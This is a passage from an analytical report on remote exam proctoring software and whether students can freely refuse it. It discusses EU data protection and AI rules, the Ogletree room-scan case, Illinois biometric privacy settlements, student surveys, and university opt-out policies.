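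The Act's ban on emotion recognition in education has applied since February 2025, with exceptions for medical and safety reasons. A university may not, for example, use AI to infer nervousness from a student's face or voice, even if it thinks nervous students are more likely to be cheating. The ban doesn't cover most proctoring, though. According to the European Commission's 2025 guidelines on prohibited practices, universities may track where students look during an online exam to detect unauthorised material, because this doesn't involve inferring emotions. Software that analyses facial expressions, as McMaster said Respondus Monitor did, could come closer to breaching the ban, depending on what it infers.

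None of these rules lets a student refuse. A university has to consider how to reduce harm in its impact assessment, which might lead it to offer a human invigilator, but it could also conclude that human review of the flags is enough.

Students could lose some of their power to refuse. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed an exception to the GDPR's ban on biometric processing. It would allow software to confirm a person's identity without explicit consent if that person had sole control of the biometric data or the means of checking them. The proposal doesn't appear to have become law. The July 2026 amendment changed the AI Act but not this part of the GDPR. The Spanish authority's latest guide to biometric access systems also still discusses explicit consent, though that is only indirect evidence.

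Even if the EU adopts the exception, it may not cover much exam software. It might cover a face template that stays on the student's laptop under a key that only the student holds. It probably would not cover a template that the university or its supplier keeps on a server, so the university would still need explicit consent or another exception.

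## Room scans in Ohio and biometric releases in Illinois

The United States has no general data protection law like the GDPR, so American students who object to exam monitoring have had to use laws written for other purposes. A chemistry student at Cleveland State University, a public university in Ohio, relied on the Fourth Amendment, which bans unreasonable searches by the government. The student won in 2022, but an appeal court later set aside the judgment. Students in Illinois relied on a 2008 state law about fingerprints and face scans. They obtained settlements worth millions of dollars, but the law doesn't entitle anyone to refuse the software and still sit the exam.

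### Two hours' notice

The student, Ogletree, was taking five courses in spring 2021, when the university taught mostly online because of the pandemic. The General Chemistry II syllabus let the professor and the invigilators ask any student to show their surroundings before, during or after an exam. Ogletree disputed this rule in January, and the professor removed it three days later.

According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Ohio in *Ogletree v. Cleveland State University* (2022), the university's testing office emailed Ogletree at 10:25 on 17 February, about two hours before a 12:30 exam, to say that an invigilator would be checking "your ID, your surroundings and your materials". Ogletree replied 15 minutes later that there were confidential tax documents around the work area and not enough time to secure them. The invigilator asked for a room scan anyway, and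 Ogletree complied. The room was Ogletree's bedroom, the only suitable place for an exam in a home shared with a mother and two siblings.

The scan took less than a minute, perhaps as little as ten seconds. Other students taking the exam could see it, and an outside company kept the recording.

A member of the university's staff supervised this exam over a live video call, without AI proctoring, according to Respondus' *Our Take on the Ogletree Ruling*. Respondus adds that Ogletree had proposed Respondus' own software as a less intrusive option. Live webcam supervision was the alternative in version E of the earlier example, but here it led to the intrusion that Ogletree challenged in court.

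The case still mattered for AI proctoring because the court found that the recorded instructions for both products the university licensed, from Respondus and Honorlock, included a room scan. Honorlock replies in its *Room Scans FAQs* (2022) that it has never required room scans and that universities can switch them off.

### An exam on campus, perhaps

Ogletree claimed he could not have taken the exam in person. Anyone attending class on campus had to pass a daily health assessment, and Ogletree, who had immune system problems, did not pass it. He also had relatives at high risk from the virus.

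In its first opinion, of 22 August 2022, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Ohio wrote that the university would not permit Ogletree to take tests on campus. The university asked the court to correct this and, according to Honorlock, argued that it had offered Ogletree an exam on campus, so he could have avoided the scan. In the amended opinion of December 2022, the judge added the words "according to the complaint" to the statement about the refusal, but still counted Ogletree's limited options against the university.

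So the case never established whether Ogletree could have taken another exam. If the university was right, its offer resembled those at Bocconi and UNIR, where an exam hall was open but some students had medical reasons to avoid it.

It's also unclear what would have happened if Ogletree had refused the scan. The invigilator testified that no student had ever refused, and that she knew of no policy for it. She would have let a student who refused take the exam and then told the professor. Ogletree might have faced no penalty for refusing, or he might have lost credit for the whole exam, and he had no rule to consult in the two hours available.

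### Why the scan counted as a search

Under the Fourth Amendment, the government conducts a search when it intrudes on privacy that a person expects and society accepts as reasonable. The university argued that nobody could reasonably expect to avoid room scans, because they were standard in the industry and students routinely went along with them. It cited Supreme Court cases in which police had spotted marijuana plants from the air. Judge J. Philip Calabrese replied that a pilot sees what is already open to view, whereas a room scan shows what is behind walls.

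The judge accepted that Ogletree was the only student known to have objected, but didn't think this mattered, because the home remains private for any student who objects, even if nearly all the others put up with the scans. The Erfurt court reasoned similarly when it held that tolerating a procedure isn't the same as consenting to it.

The university also relied on *Wyman v. James*, a 1971 Supreme Court case in which a mother receiving welfare wanted to refuse a home visit by her caseworker without losing her benefits. The Court held that the visit wasn't a search under the Fourth Amendment because nobody forced her to allow it and refusing wasn't a crime. If she refused, the visit didn't take place and her benefits stopped. Lower courts later applied the same reasoning to other welfare programmes, and one appeal court applied it to landlords who needed a rental licence.

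Cleveland State argued that its scans were milder still because no official physically entered the home, the student chose where to point the camera, and losing credit for an exam was less serious than losing welfare. On this view, a student who refuses gives up a conditional benefit and is neither coerced nor punished by the university.

Forfeiting a benefit and suffering a penalty can leave a person in the same position, so the difference depends on the baseline, as does the distinction philosophers draw between offers and threats. If the baseline is a person with no exam credit, the scan is a condition of gaining some. If it is an enrolled student who has paid for a chemistry course and attended since January, withholding the credit takes something away. The GDPR's rule against detriment would cover the student on the second description and quite possibly on the first. It would surely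 cover a mother who lost the money she lived on, yet in *Wyman* that loss didn't turn the visit into a search.

Calabrese gave two main reasons for not following *Wyman*. First, he limited it to a fairly distinct situation, in which the state gives welfare to all recipients on condition of a limited, consensual check that the money benefits a child. A university place is a privilege, not a benefit that every citizen has a right to. Second, Cleveland State had no consistent policy. Professors and invigilators decided when to scan, other students could watch, and the consequences of refusing were uncertain.

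The point about privilege is puzzling. If the state may attach a home visit to money that a family needs for food, one would expect it to have more freedom to attach a short camera sweep to a university course. The point about inconsistency is better, since people can't sensibly decide whether to give up a benefit if they don't know whether they will lose it. But a university could answer it by announcing that the scan is mandatory and that anyone who refuses gets a zero. That rule would be worse for objectors, yet closer to the home-visit condition in *Wyman*. Under the GDPR, the same announcement would be good evidence that consent wasn't free.

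American law limits the conditions that a government can attach to benefits. In *Perry v. Sindermann* (1972), which concerned a teacher at a Texas state college, the Supreme Court held that the government may not deny someone a benefit on a basis that infringes their constitutional rights, even if they have no right to the benefit itself. A student could argue that a zero for refusing a search does this. But this argument works only if the scan counts as a search, and under *Wyman*, a visit that people can decline may not be a search even if they lose a benefit by refusing.

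### Why the search was unreasonable

Since the Fourth Amendment bans only unreasonable searches, Calabrese then had to weigh the scan against the university's reasons for it. Officials can sometimes search people they don't suspect of wrongdoing if they have a special need other than ordinary law enforcement. Courts consider how private the thing searched is, how intrusive the search is, how important the government's concern is, and how well the search addresses that concern.

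The university won only on the importance of its concern, since Ogletree agreed that it had a legitimate interest in honest exams.

On privacy, Cleveland State relied on a case in which the Supreme Court had allowed schools to drug-test pupils without suspicion. Calabrese answered that those pupils were minors in the school's care who had to attend, whereas Ogletree was an adult who had enrolled by choice. Universities usually cite free enrolment against students, as the Open University of Catalonia did. Here free enrolment helped the student, because an adult who chooses to attend a university doesn't give it authority to supervise their home.

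The judge described the scan as minimally intrusive. He also accepted that students give up some privacy when they enrol, and thought that in normal times a student who cared about privacy could choose courses with in-person tests. But Cleveland State had made such choices "opaque, at best" by letting each professor decide whether to use room scans, and the pandemic had limited those choices further. Ogletree also had good reason to think the matter was settled until the email arrived that morning.

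The university's case was weakest on whether room scans work. Students didn't have to stay on camera for the whole exam, so they could look at a phone or notes in another room. Apart from a possible deterrent effect, the university offered little argument or evidence that the scans stopped cheating, and its professors used them only sporadically. Calabrese mentioned that a final project or paper might remove the need for scans, although the Fourth Amendment doesn't require the least intrusive method.

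The Ohio judge expected the university to show that its method was effective, whereas in the Amsterdam case the burden fell mainly on the students. A university can collect that evidence much more easily than a student can.

### An order for one student, later vacated

In December 2022 Calabrese permanently barred the university from scanning Ogletree's room without offering a reasonable alternative "or, alternatively", without express consent. This could mean that the university needed both, but he also listed "securing consent" as one of several lawful ways to protect its exams, which suggests that either would be enough. If so, express consent might have been enough even from a student who was offered no alternative. He didn't explain what would make that consent valid.

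Ogletree asked for an order protecting all students. The judge refused, partly because there was no evidence that the other students hadn't consented. Under the GDPR, the burden of proof would be reversed, since a university that relies on consent has to prove it. Ogletree couldn't get damages either, because the Eleventh Amendment protects states from damages claims in federal court.

Both sides appealed. Honorlock reports that on 4 December 2023 the Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit granted the university's motion to vacate the judgment, dismissed the appeals and sent the case back with instructions to dismiss the complaint. The docket on PacerMonitor (2022) confirms that the appeal ended that day. In *The Constitution and Online Exams*, Benne attributes the outcome to procedural reasons. Appeal courts often issue these orders together when a dispute has become moot, for example because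 a student has left the university, and that may be what happened here.

The appeal court therefore doesn't seem to have decided whether room scans are unconstitutional. No later court appears to have followed Calabrese's ruling, and none has to, since a vacated judgment isn't a precedent. Morehouse (2024), in *Ogletree v. Cleveland State University and the Future of Remote Learning*, left open whether the ruling was an aberration or the first of many. So far it looks like an aberration, but a public university would be unwise to assume the next judge will disagree with it.

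Benne also notes that the district court never analysed whether Ogletree consented by doing the scan. A future court might well have to decide that question. American law requires consent to a search to be voluntary, but since *Schneckloth v. Bustamonte* (1973) the police have not had to prove that a person knew they could refuse. Benne wants courts to be stricter with universities by considering the unequal power between teachers and students and requiring that students know of their right to refuse. Ogletree hardly consented by that standard, because he raised a problem by email and received the same demand two hours later.

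### More text to agree to

Ten days after the first ruling, Cleveland State emailed all students that remotely supervised exams might require a room scan, and told teaching staff that they could keep using Honorlock, Respondus and ProctorU. The email addressed the problem of short notice but gave students no new way to refuse a scan.

Respondus changed its terms of use so that students who take an exam at home now agree to let the company record their "surrounding workspace area" and analyse the recording. Students see these terms every time they start an exam. The company also suggests telling students in the syllabus to choose a place where they are comfortable being filmed, but this is little help to a student whose bedroom is the only quiet room in the house.

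The Fourth Amendment binds only the government. Above the Law's *Fourth Amendment Decision Isn't Going To Stop LSAT Or Law Schools* (2022) pointed out within days that the ruling would not affect private law schools or the privately run LSAT. A student at a private university who faced the same scan with the same notice would have had no constitutional claim.

### What an Illinois release requires

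The Illinois General Assembly's *Biometric Information Privacy Act* (2008) regulates how private organisations handle fingerprints, voiceprints, eye scans and scans of hand or face geometry. Photographs don't count as biometric identifiers, so a webcam recording or a room scan falls outside the Act unless software also extracts a voiceprint or measures a face.

Before obtaining someone's biometric data, an organisation must tell them in writing that it is doing so, why, and for how long. It must then get a "written release", which the Act defines as informed written consent, an electronic signature or, for employees, a release they sign as a condition of employment.

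The definition contains no equivalent of "freely given". The Act does not invalidate a release because the person would have lost something by refusing, and it does not require the organisation to offer another method. The employment clause expressly accepts releases signed to get or keep a job. Italy's authority fined the school in Tropea even though its staff could avoid fingerprinting, whereas a private employer in Illinois can make fingerprinting compulsory if it uses the right form.

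The Act does not address whether a student's signature given under threat of a zero counts as consent. A student could argue that it does not, but would have to find support outside the Act.

The Act bans organisations from selling or otherwise profiting from biometric data, even when the person has signed a release. Organisations must also destroy the data once they have achieved the original purpose or within three years of the person's last contact with them, whichever comes first. These rules protect students who click to agree without reading, while the release requirement barely protects them.

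### One payment per person

The Act became famous because people can sue under it without proving how much harm they suffered. For each violation, they can claim $1,000 if the organisation was negligent and $5,000 if it acted intentionally or recklessly, or their actual losses if those are greater. The organisation may also have to pay the claimants' legal fees.

The Illinois Supreme Court read the Act in *Cothron v. White Castle* to allow a separate claim for every scan. Under that reading, software that repeatedly checks a face during an exam could have led to ruinous damages. An amendment in August 2024 limited each person to one recovery for repeated collection of the same data by the same method, as Inside Privacy's *Seventh Circuit Holds That BIPA Amendment Applies Retroactively* explains.

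On 1 April 2026 the federal appeal court for the region applied this limit to cases that were already pending in 2024. According to the Illinois State Bar Association's *Clay v. Union Pacific Railroad Company* (2026), the judges reasoned that the amendment changed only the damages available, not what the law required. A student who sat 12 exams with unlawful face checks, like the one in Erfurt, could once have claimed at least $12,000 for negligent collection but can now claim $1,000, plus possibly another payment if the company passed the data on.

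That is still far more than the 200 euros awarded in Erfurt, but few test takers in Illinois have received anything like $1,000.

### Suits against software companies

In early 2021 students began a wave of class actions over AI proctoring under Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA). Faegre Drinker's *Exam Proctoring Software Targeted in New Wave of BIPA Class Action Litigation* linked the wave to the sums at stake. A court had recently approved a $650 million settlement with Facebook under the same Act. Students from Lewis University and DePaul University were already suing Respondus when two more Illinois residents joined them, according to Biometric Update's *Online proctor faces third biometric privacy suit, as BIPA arbitration rules considered*.

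These cases were narrow. In one, according to *Respondus Hit with Privacy Class Action*, the plaintiffs alleged that the company had failed to make proper disclosures or obtain consent before its new terms of use took effect on 21 January 2021. A student who sat an exam that February might have seen better terms but faced the same software and the same choice between accepting them and missing the exam.

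The DePaulia's *Decision expected in suit against testing company used by DePaul students* reports that a judge rejected several attempts by Respondus to have the case dismissed. The company then settled for $6.25 million. Top Class Actions (2023) estimated that each claimant would get about $50. In *BIPA Settlement*, Respondus denied breaking the law and stated that its software had never stored biometric information on its servers or elsewhere. It believed it would have won, but only after years of litigation. Proving that it stored nothing would not have decided the case, because the Act requires a release for capturing biometric data as well as for storing it.

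Other companies settled too:

- ExamSoft, which makes exam software, agreed to a settlement worth over $2.25 million for students who used it between January 2020 and May 2021, according to Bursor & Fisher's *ExamSoft Class Action Settlement* (2022), a page by the students' law firm.
- Pearson, the testing company, set up a fund of $18,224,000, and Claim Depot's *Pearson Testing $18.2M BIPA Class Action Settlement* gives June 2025 as the deadline for claims.
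- Google agreed to pay $8.75 million over its Workspace for Education products, which aren't proctoring software. Bursor & Fisher's *Google Education Privacy Settlement Approved* (2025) dates the final approval to 17 October 2025.

These cases settled without a ruling on whether a student's release is valid when the university requires it. The settlement payments give companies a strong reason to write proper notices but almost no reason to let students refuse, since a company with proper forms owes nothing to the people who signed them unwillingly.

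### Universities as financial institutions

The universities that chose the software mostly escaped liability. The Act doesn't apply to financial institutions covered by the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, a 1999 federal law on financial privacy. Several universities argued that they were financial institutions because they lend money to students and help administer federal loans.

Shaak reports in *Lawsuit Claims DePaul's Respondus Remote Exam Proctoring Tool Infringed on Ill. Students' Privacy Rights* that federal judge Robert Gettleman dismissed the case against DePaul on this ground in November 2022. Suits against Northwestern University and Bradley University had failed for the same reason earlier that year.

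The judges applied the exemption as written, since it covers the whole institution and not only its financial records. But the result is strange, because a university's student loans have nothing to do with whether it should tell students that software is measuring their faces. The federal law about financial data doesn't require the university to tell them.

Public universities faced even less risk of liability, because the Act excludes state agencies and local government. It also excludes contractors while they are working for those bodies, which could protect a software company whenever its customer is a public university. This may be why students' shares of the ExamSoft settlement depended on whether they had taken the exam at a public school, at a private school or for admission to the Illinois bar.

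### What an objector can do

The Ohio case was about whether a public university may demand the scan as a condition of the exam. In Illinois the condition itself was never in doubt, and the students sued because nobody had given them the right form. A student's options therefore depend on what they object to, and on who owns the university:

| | Public university in Illinois | Private university in Illinois |
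|---|---|---|
| Fourth Amendment claim over a room scan | Possible, but no binding ruling in the student's favour | No |
| Biometric claim against the university | No | No, if it counts as a financial institution |
| Biometric claim against the software company | Doubtful, because of the exemption for contractors | Yes, if the notice or release was missing |

None of these claims gets a student an alternative exam in time. Ogletree sat the exam in February 2021 and did not win until August 2022. The most useful result was probably that Cleveland State stopped asking Ogletree for room scans during the case. It could have done this in January 2021 without a lawsuit.

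Illinois law does less for students who object to a biometric release than for those who were never asked to sign one. If the company failed to ask for a release, the student can take the exam and perhaps claim $50 a few years later. If the company followed the law, a student who signs has probably lost that claim, and one who refuses cannot take the exam.

State laws differ considerably. Workplace Privacy Report's *BIPA and Beyond* (2026) contrasts the definitions of biometric data in Illinois and California. Colorado's law is closer to the European rule. Since July 2025, it has banned organisations covered by the state's privacy act from refusing someone a service because they won't consent to the use of their biometric data, unless that data is necessary for the service. A student there could point to human invigilators as proof that an exam doesn't require a face template. However, Colorado's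 privacy act also exempts financial institutions, so the argument that succeeded for DePaul might work there too.

For most American students, the university's own policy will matter more than any of these laws. Honorlock knows of customers that let students opt out of room scans or of online testing entirely. Its software also allows exceptions for individual students, so a professor could excuse one objector from the scan without changing anyone else's exam.

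## What students understand and how free they feel to refuse

Courts and regulators mostly judged students' freedom to refuse by reading the university's rules, while researchers have asked the students themselves. Nearly all of those surveyed had to use proctoring software, but a fair number didn't mind.

### Compulsory exams in late 2020

Balash, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Examining the Examiners*, surveyed 102 people in the United States who had taken an exam with proctoring software. In November and December 2020, they recruited 27 through Reddit and 75 through Prolific, a website that pays people to answer surveys.

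Of the 102 participants, 99 said the software was compulsory. Answering "no" meant saying that other forms of assessment were available and that they had opted for the software. So the survey shows that about 97% knew of no alternative. Some of them may still have had one, if their universities made exceptions for students who asked, as Erfurt perhaps did.

In the sample, 56% preferred traditional exams and 30% preferred online proctored ones, so at least a quarter were compelled to take a kind of exam they preferred anyway. About half found proctoring too invasive. Asked whether it was a reasonable trade of privacy for honest exams, 41% said yes and 39% said no. The pandemic probably made some students more tolerant of proctoring, since exam halls carried a risk of infection.

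Several participants were afraid of the software. One worried that any small movement or sound would get them flagged for cheating, though only two of the 102 participants said the software had ever accused them. In *Out of my control*, Pokorny, Ballen and colleagues surveyed students in 11 science courses at three American public universities, and these students also reported mental health concerns about remote proctoring.

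Bocconi's students worried instead that refusing the online exam would hurt their grades. Balash and colleagues report no results on this. This gap is serious because even a free in-person exam nearby is little use to a student who thinks that asking for it looks like admitting to cheating.

### More acceptance four years later

Hutchinson, Ly and colleagues (2026), in *Re-Examining the Examiners*, repeated the survey on Prolific in August and September 2024. Their participants were much more favourable to the software:

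| | Balash and colleagues, 2020 | Hutchinson and colleagues, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 102 | 127 |
| Aged 18 to 24 | 72% | Under 10% |
| Had to use the software | 97% | 86% |
| Preferred it to a traditional exam | 30% | 53% |
| Found it a reasonable trade between privacy and exam integrity | 41% | 77% |
| Found it a good way to monitor remote exams | 50% | Over 75% |

The two groups are hard to compare. Only about a fifth of the 2024 participants were current students, and some had used the software for professional exams. Hutchinson and colleagues found no significant difference between students' and other participants' views on privacy, but with fewer than 30 students they could easily have missed one.

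Neither people who answer paid online surveys nor those who review proctoring extensions in Google's Chrome Web Store are a fair sample of students. The survey respondents may also be unusually relaxed about sharing data. The extensions' reviewers mostly disliked them, giving an average of about 1.5 stars out of five. Of the 363 reviews the researchers read, only six said the writer liked the product.

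Still, some of the change is probably real. Hutchinson and colleagues attribute it partly to convenience and partly to resignation, as people come to see losing privacy as a condition of taking part in digital life. Some participants saw no point in refusing because the companies already had so much of their data.

These two explanations have different implications for consent. A student who has come to like home exams may now agree willingly. A student who has given up objecting also clicks "I agree" and may even tick "comfortable" in a survey, but is no freer to refuse than before. As with Nozick's baseline, what people have come to expect doesn't reliably show what they were owed. Between the two surveys, attitudes changed far more than the share of people who had to use the software.

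### What students know about the software

Balash and colleagues asked the 65 participants who had installed a browser extension what they thought it did. Of these, 42% wrote that it locked down their browser, but only 12% mentioned data collection, 9% the webcam and 6% the microphone. The question was open-ended, so people may have left out things they knew. But fewer than half removed the extension afterwards, even though some extensions can become active again on any page whose address looks like that of an online quiz. Proctorio's extension requested 22 browser permissions.

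A few participants weren't worried because they trusted their university to have checked the software. One believed the university "would not use the proctoring service if their software was dangerous". This trust is sensible because few people could inspect the software themselves, but it makes a student's agreement only as well informed as the university's own checks, and Bocconi and McMaster both had faulty contracts with their supplier.

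Hutchinson and colleagues report that people in the 2024 survey who were more aware of the monitoring methods were less likely to prefer proctored exams. If so, the software is popular partly because people don't know much about it. But they report an odds ratio of 8.2, and a ratio above one normally means "more likely". Unless they coded the answers in reverse, the direction of the result is unclear.

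Students also accept some parts of monitoring and object to others. In *Online Proctoring*, Terpstra, De Rooij and Schouten (2023) had 456 students rate the acceptability of 1,064 "information flows", each combining a type of information, a recipient and a condition for sharing it. Ratings varied considerably, and under certain conditions students accepted sharing data with their teachers, even though teachers had no part in the proctoring. Hutchinson and colleagues add that the same students had significant concerns about outside companies getting sensitive information.

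This supports the GDPR's requirement that consent be specific, because a single "I agree" button can't record these differences. Terpstra and colleagues also found that students sometimes became more willing to share highly sensitive information that the researchers thought nobody should share. So even carefully measured consent doesn't prove that a university should collect the information.

### Whether anyone reads the terms

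Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch (2016), in *The Biggest Lie on the Internet*, tested how people read terms of service when they join a social network. Their participants were 543 undergraduates in a communications class, who thought they were signing up for a new site. Sovern recounts on a consumer law blog that, by accepting the terms, they agreed to hand over their first-born child.

Fortune (2016) reports that 74% of participants in a study skipped the privacy policy entirely and 98% missed trick clauses. According to UConn Today's *The Privacy Paradox* (2016), Oeldorf-Hirsch concluded that "notice and choice", the practice of telling people about data collection and letting them decide, is broken.

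Students probably don't read proctoring terms more carefully than the experiment's participants read a social network's terms, even though more is at stake in an exam. The participants could decide not to join the network, but a student who has to accept the terms within minutes to sit a compulsory exam gains almost nothing by reading them, and may start the exam worried about what they say.

When students don't read the terms, the problem is more a lack of information than pressure to agree. A university could fix much of this by telling students, in three plain sentences a month before the exam, what the software records, whether it measures faces, and how to sit the exam without it. The third sentence would be the most useful because it gives students a reason to read the other two.

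### How many students opt out

Few universities seem to have published how many students refuse the software when they can. In the 2021 survey by Giannopoulou and colleagues, which drew 194 responses, only 8.7% said they were offered the option to take an exam without proctoring. This figure can't be generalised.

In autumn 2020, Delft University of Technology in the Netherlands let students sit proctored exams on campus instead, under human invigilators. Delta, the university's news site, reports that 24 students signed up, although there was room for 30 a day. About 40% of them, roughly ten people, gave privacy as their reason. Another 40% had no good place to work, including students who lived beside a construction site, and 20% had personal reasons.

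The previous academic year, more than 2,500 Delft students had signed a petition against surveillance software. Comparing that number with the few who chose to take exams on campus isn't a fair test of whether the signers meant it. The university had since dropped Proctorio and chosen RP Now, a company whose staff review the recordings. Only about 15% of exams used proctoring, so many who signed may not have had one. The university had also barely promoted the campus option, and going to campus during a pandemic had its own risks.

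De Bruijn's *Opt-out for 44 students* reports that, in another exam period that academic year, 44 students opted out of a total of 78 exams. Aerospace engineering accounted for 61 of these requests. The faculty held 16 of the 43 proctored exams, but it still had almost four requests per exam, compared with fewer than one elsewhere. Larger classes might explain this difference, but publicity probably helped, since the faculty's student council had told students about the option.

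Delft's figures don't include the number of candidates, so nobody can calculate an opt-out rate from them. But they suggest that a low number of refusals, or none, as at Cleveland State, is weak evidence that students are content.

Bavaria went further and gave students a legal right to choose an in-person exam in the same exam period. IHF, the state's institute for research on higher education, evaluated how this worked, relying mainly on surveys because universities hadn't systematically counted their remote exams. Of the 28 student representatives who answered questions about this right, 75% disagreed that students had been properly informed about it, and 85% disagreed that students had enough opportunity to use it. Some reported that students never learned they had a choice, or that in practice there was no in-person exam to choose.

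This is a small group, and representatives may hear more from unhappy students than from happy ones. Humans also seem to have supervised most of the written remote exams by video, since only about 10% of faculties had used automated supervision. The representatives rated data protection and automated supervision as fairly minor problems, well below unequal exam conditions and poor equipment. They complained instead that students often didn't get in practice a right they had in law.

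### Feeling unfree and being unfree

Students can feel they have to accept proctoring even when they are free to refuse it. If Bavarian students never heard about the in-person exam, for example, they probably felt forced to accept the camera, although they had a legal right to refuse.

The opposite mistake, feeling free to refuse when refusal is penalised, is harder to detect. One participant in the 2024 survey enjoyed proctored exams because they enforced discipline. A student like this has no reason to find out what would happen if they refused, and may feel free even if refusing would mean a zero.

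Whether consent is free under the GDPR depends on what happens to people who refuse, not on how free they feel. The Catalan authority could establish without a survey that students who refused face recognition were marked "Not presented". Under most of the philosophical theories, free consent also depends on students' options or the university's conduct rather than on students' feelings.

Students' beliefs are still useful evidence. If a university's rules promise an alternative and most of its students say they had none, the university has probably hidden it or made it too hard to get. The university could easily check this by asking students before an exam whether they know how to opt out, what they think they would lose by doing so, and whether they expect the examiner to hold it against them. It could then compare the answers with its own rules and with the number of students who opted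 out. None of the surveys described here did this.

Professors may not notice the problem on their own. In the 2020 survey, 70% of those who had to use the software said their instructor required it. *Adoption of AI-based proctoring platforms* (Malhotra and Chhabra, 2026) studied students, parents and professors, and found that privacy and fairness concerns were prominent only among students. Professors were also sceptical of the software, but because they saw little teaching value in it.

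### Students who prefer the software

Many students have good reasons to want an exam at home. One participant in the 2024 survey lived an hour by bus or a $30 taxi ride from the nearest exam centre. Another had a family to look after and mentioned the price of petrol. Of 29 people who had taken proctored exams both during and after the pandemic, 21 did not want to go back to in-person exams. The Bavarian representatives thought remote exams especially helped students with disabilities or family duties. The students who wrote in support of UNIR also cited the cost of travel.

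The preference may be even stronger among students who already study online. Proctorio's *Proctoring decisions can't be made in a vacuum* cites a 2021 study of 245 online students in which 64% made AI proctoring their first choice and 4% chose in-person exams. Proctorio sells the software and has an interest in this result, but it could still be right, since many people choose an online course because they can't easily get to a campus.

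Banning the software to protect objectors would therefore hurt a lot of students. Any fair policy has to count that as a real cost.

Their preference doesn't show that other students were free to refuse, though. If 64 students in a hundred prefer the software and four want an exam hall, a university that relies on consent as its legal basis still needs each of those four to consent. Majority support can be a good reason to make remote exams the default, but giving a student zero for refusing is still a penalty.

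Many of these preferences are also more about where the exam is taken than about the software. In the two American surveys, people compared online proctored exams with traditional ones, so anyone who wanted to stay at home could say so only by favouring the software. They might have preferred to sit the same exam at home with a human checking their identity card, as UNIR arranged, but that wasn't an option in the question.

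In 2017, a distance student wrote on the technology site TNW about feeling "somewhat violated" by being watched and listened to at home for three hours during an exam, and about not really having a choice. Remote exams were a necessity for students like this one, because work, family or distance ruled out a traditional degree. The student might well have chosen online exams in a survey despite feeling this way about the monitoring.

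Disabled students can face the same conflict more acutely. A student who can't easily travel may depend on the home exam but also have involuntary movements that make the software more likely to flag them. If the only alternative is an exam hall, the students who most need to avoid the software may also find it hardest to get there.

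## Human invigilators as the alternative, and what choosing one costs

Some universities and colleges already let students refuse proctoring software and sit the exam under a human invigilator, but the terms vary a lot. One college makes these students pay for the invigilator, another lets the lecturer choose the alternative, and one university may send them to a computer lab where the same software monitors them.

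### Four policies that let students refuse

Wright State University, a public university in Ohio, has one of the most detailed opt-outs in its policy *Online Proctoring Software and Services*. Lecturers may use the software only if the syllabus names it before the first day of class and lists the techniques, such as room scans. Any student can refuse by writing to the lecturer at least 24 hours before an exam. The lecturer must then offer an in-person exam that isn't substantially longer or harder. Students who can't come that day because of illness, work, transport or family duties get another date.

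*Respondus Monitor Opt-Out*, a guide for instructors at Conestoga College in Ontario, says that students there also have a right to refuse. If they do, the instructor chooses either an on-campus test with a human invigilator or a different assignment. The college warns that its test centre may have few times available.

County College of Morris' *Alternatives for Online Proctoring* lets students in New Jersey use an authorised test site, but they must pay any fee the site charges.

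Bavaria's *Verordnung zur Erprobung elektronischer Fernprüfungen an den Hochschulen in Bayern* (Bayerisches Staatsministerium für Wissenschaft und Kunst, 2020), which applies until the end of 2027, allows automated supervision only in practice exams and during epidemics that restrict in-person exams. Students who choose a written remote exam normally get a human invigilator, who watches by video without recording them or monitoring the rest of the room.

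| | Wright State University | Conestoga College | County College of Morris | Bavaria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for refusing | 24 hours before | None stated | 10 business days before | None in the regulation |
| Fee | None mentioned | None mentioned | Student pays the test site | None mentioned |
| Place | Campus | Campus, unless the instructor sets an assignment | Authorised test site | In person |
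| Date | Same day, or another if the student can't come | Depends on the test centre | Not stated | Same exam period, or later in an epidemic |
| Format | Comparable exam, on paper or in a computer lab | Same test or another assignment | Supervised exam | In-person exam |
| Does the lecturer learn of the refusal? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not regulated |

None of the four requires a reason for refusing, whereas the exemptions at the Open University of Catalonia do. At Seneca Polytechnic, another Ontario college that uses the same software, the *Important Respondus Notice* tells instructors to plan an alternative for students who need certain accommodations or have technical trouble, but mentions no right to object.

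Wright State's rule that lecturers must offer an in-person exam has a serious weakness. A lecturer may meet it by running the proctoring software on a computer in a university lab. This helps students who don't want to show their bedroom or install the program on their own laptop. It does nothing for a student who objects to software judging their behaviour or measuring their face, unless the lecturer also offers a paper exam.

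Wright State also treats students who don't opt out as having consented. That wouldn't count as consent under the GDPR, which requires a clear affirmative act. Public universities in Georgia have a better procedure. According to Valdosta State University's *Remote Proctoring Policy and Faculty Guidelines and Best Practices*, students must give written consent each semester on a form that describes the monitoring in detail and states their right to request on-site testing. A university could easily combine Georgia's form with Wright State's rule that a comparable exam is available to anyone who asks.

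### No way out at North-West University

Students at North-West University in South Africa accept the rules of an online exam by taking part in it, according to NWU (2026). A tool called The Invigilator must record the student's full face and upper body throughout. The university withholds marks, pending an investigation, from students who don't enter the access code before the exam or who log out during it. It gives no special consideration for power cuts or broken cameras, and its rules include no alternative for students who object.

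The GDPR doesn't generally apply to a South African university examining its own students. If it did, this arrangement would fail as consent for two separate reasons: the Erfurt court held that taking part in an exam isn't consent to biometric processing, and withholding marks is a detriment. A withheld mark may be less final than a zero, but neither helps a student who needs the mark to graduate. The University of South Africa's *Know when your marks might be withheld!* (2024) explains that the university also withholds marks from students who don't use its prescribed tools.

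Going to an exam centre doesn't always avoid the software either. For the June 2025 exams, North-West University required distance and part-time students to install the app on their phones even if they wrote at designated centres, and warned that it might exclude those who didn't comply. But according to *The Invigilator*, NWU's FAQ page for these students, phones had to stay switched off on the floor until students used them to scan and submit their answers. So the app seems to have done far less monitoring at the centres than it does at home.

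The University of Washington's Bothell campus instead banned compulsory online proctoring. Lecturers can apply for a waiver, for example if an accrediting body requires online proctoring or if their students have used automated answers before (UW Bothell, 2023). The ban spares students from having to object, but those on a course with a waiver still need an opt-out.

### What makes another exam equivalent

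In *Meta v Bundeskartellamt* (2023), the EU's Court of Justice considered Meta's practice of combining Facebook users' activity with data from its other services and from outside websites. The court held that users must be free to refuse processing that the service doesn't need and still use the service. *Feedback paper on the European Data Protection Boards stakeholders event* (2025), by the industry body Alliance Digitale, quotes the court's requirement that users who refuse get an equivalent alternative, "if necessary for an appropriate fee".

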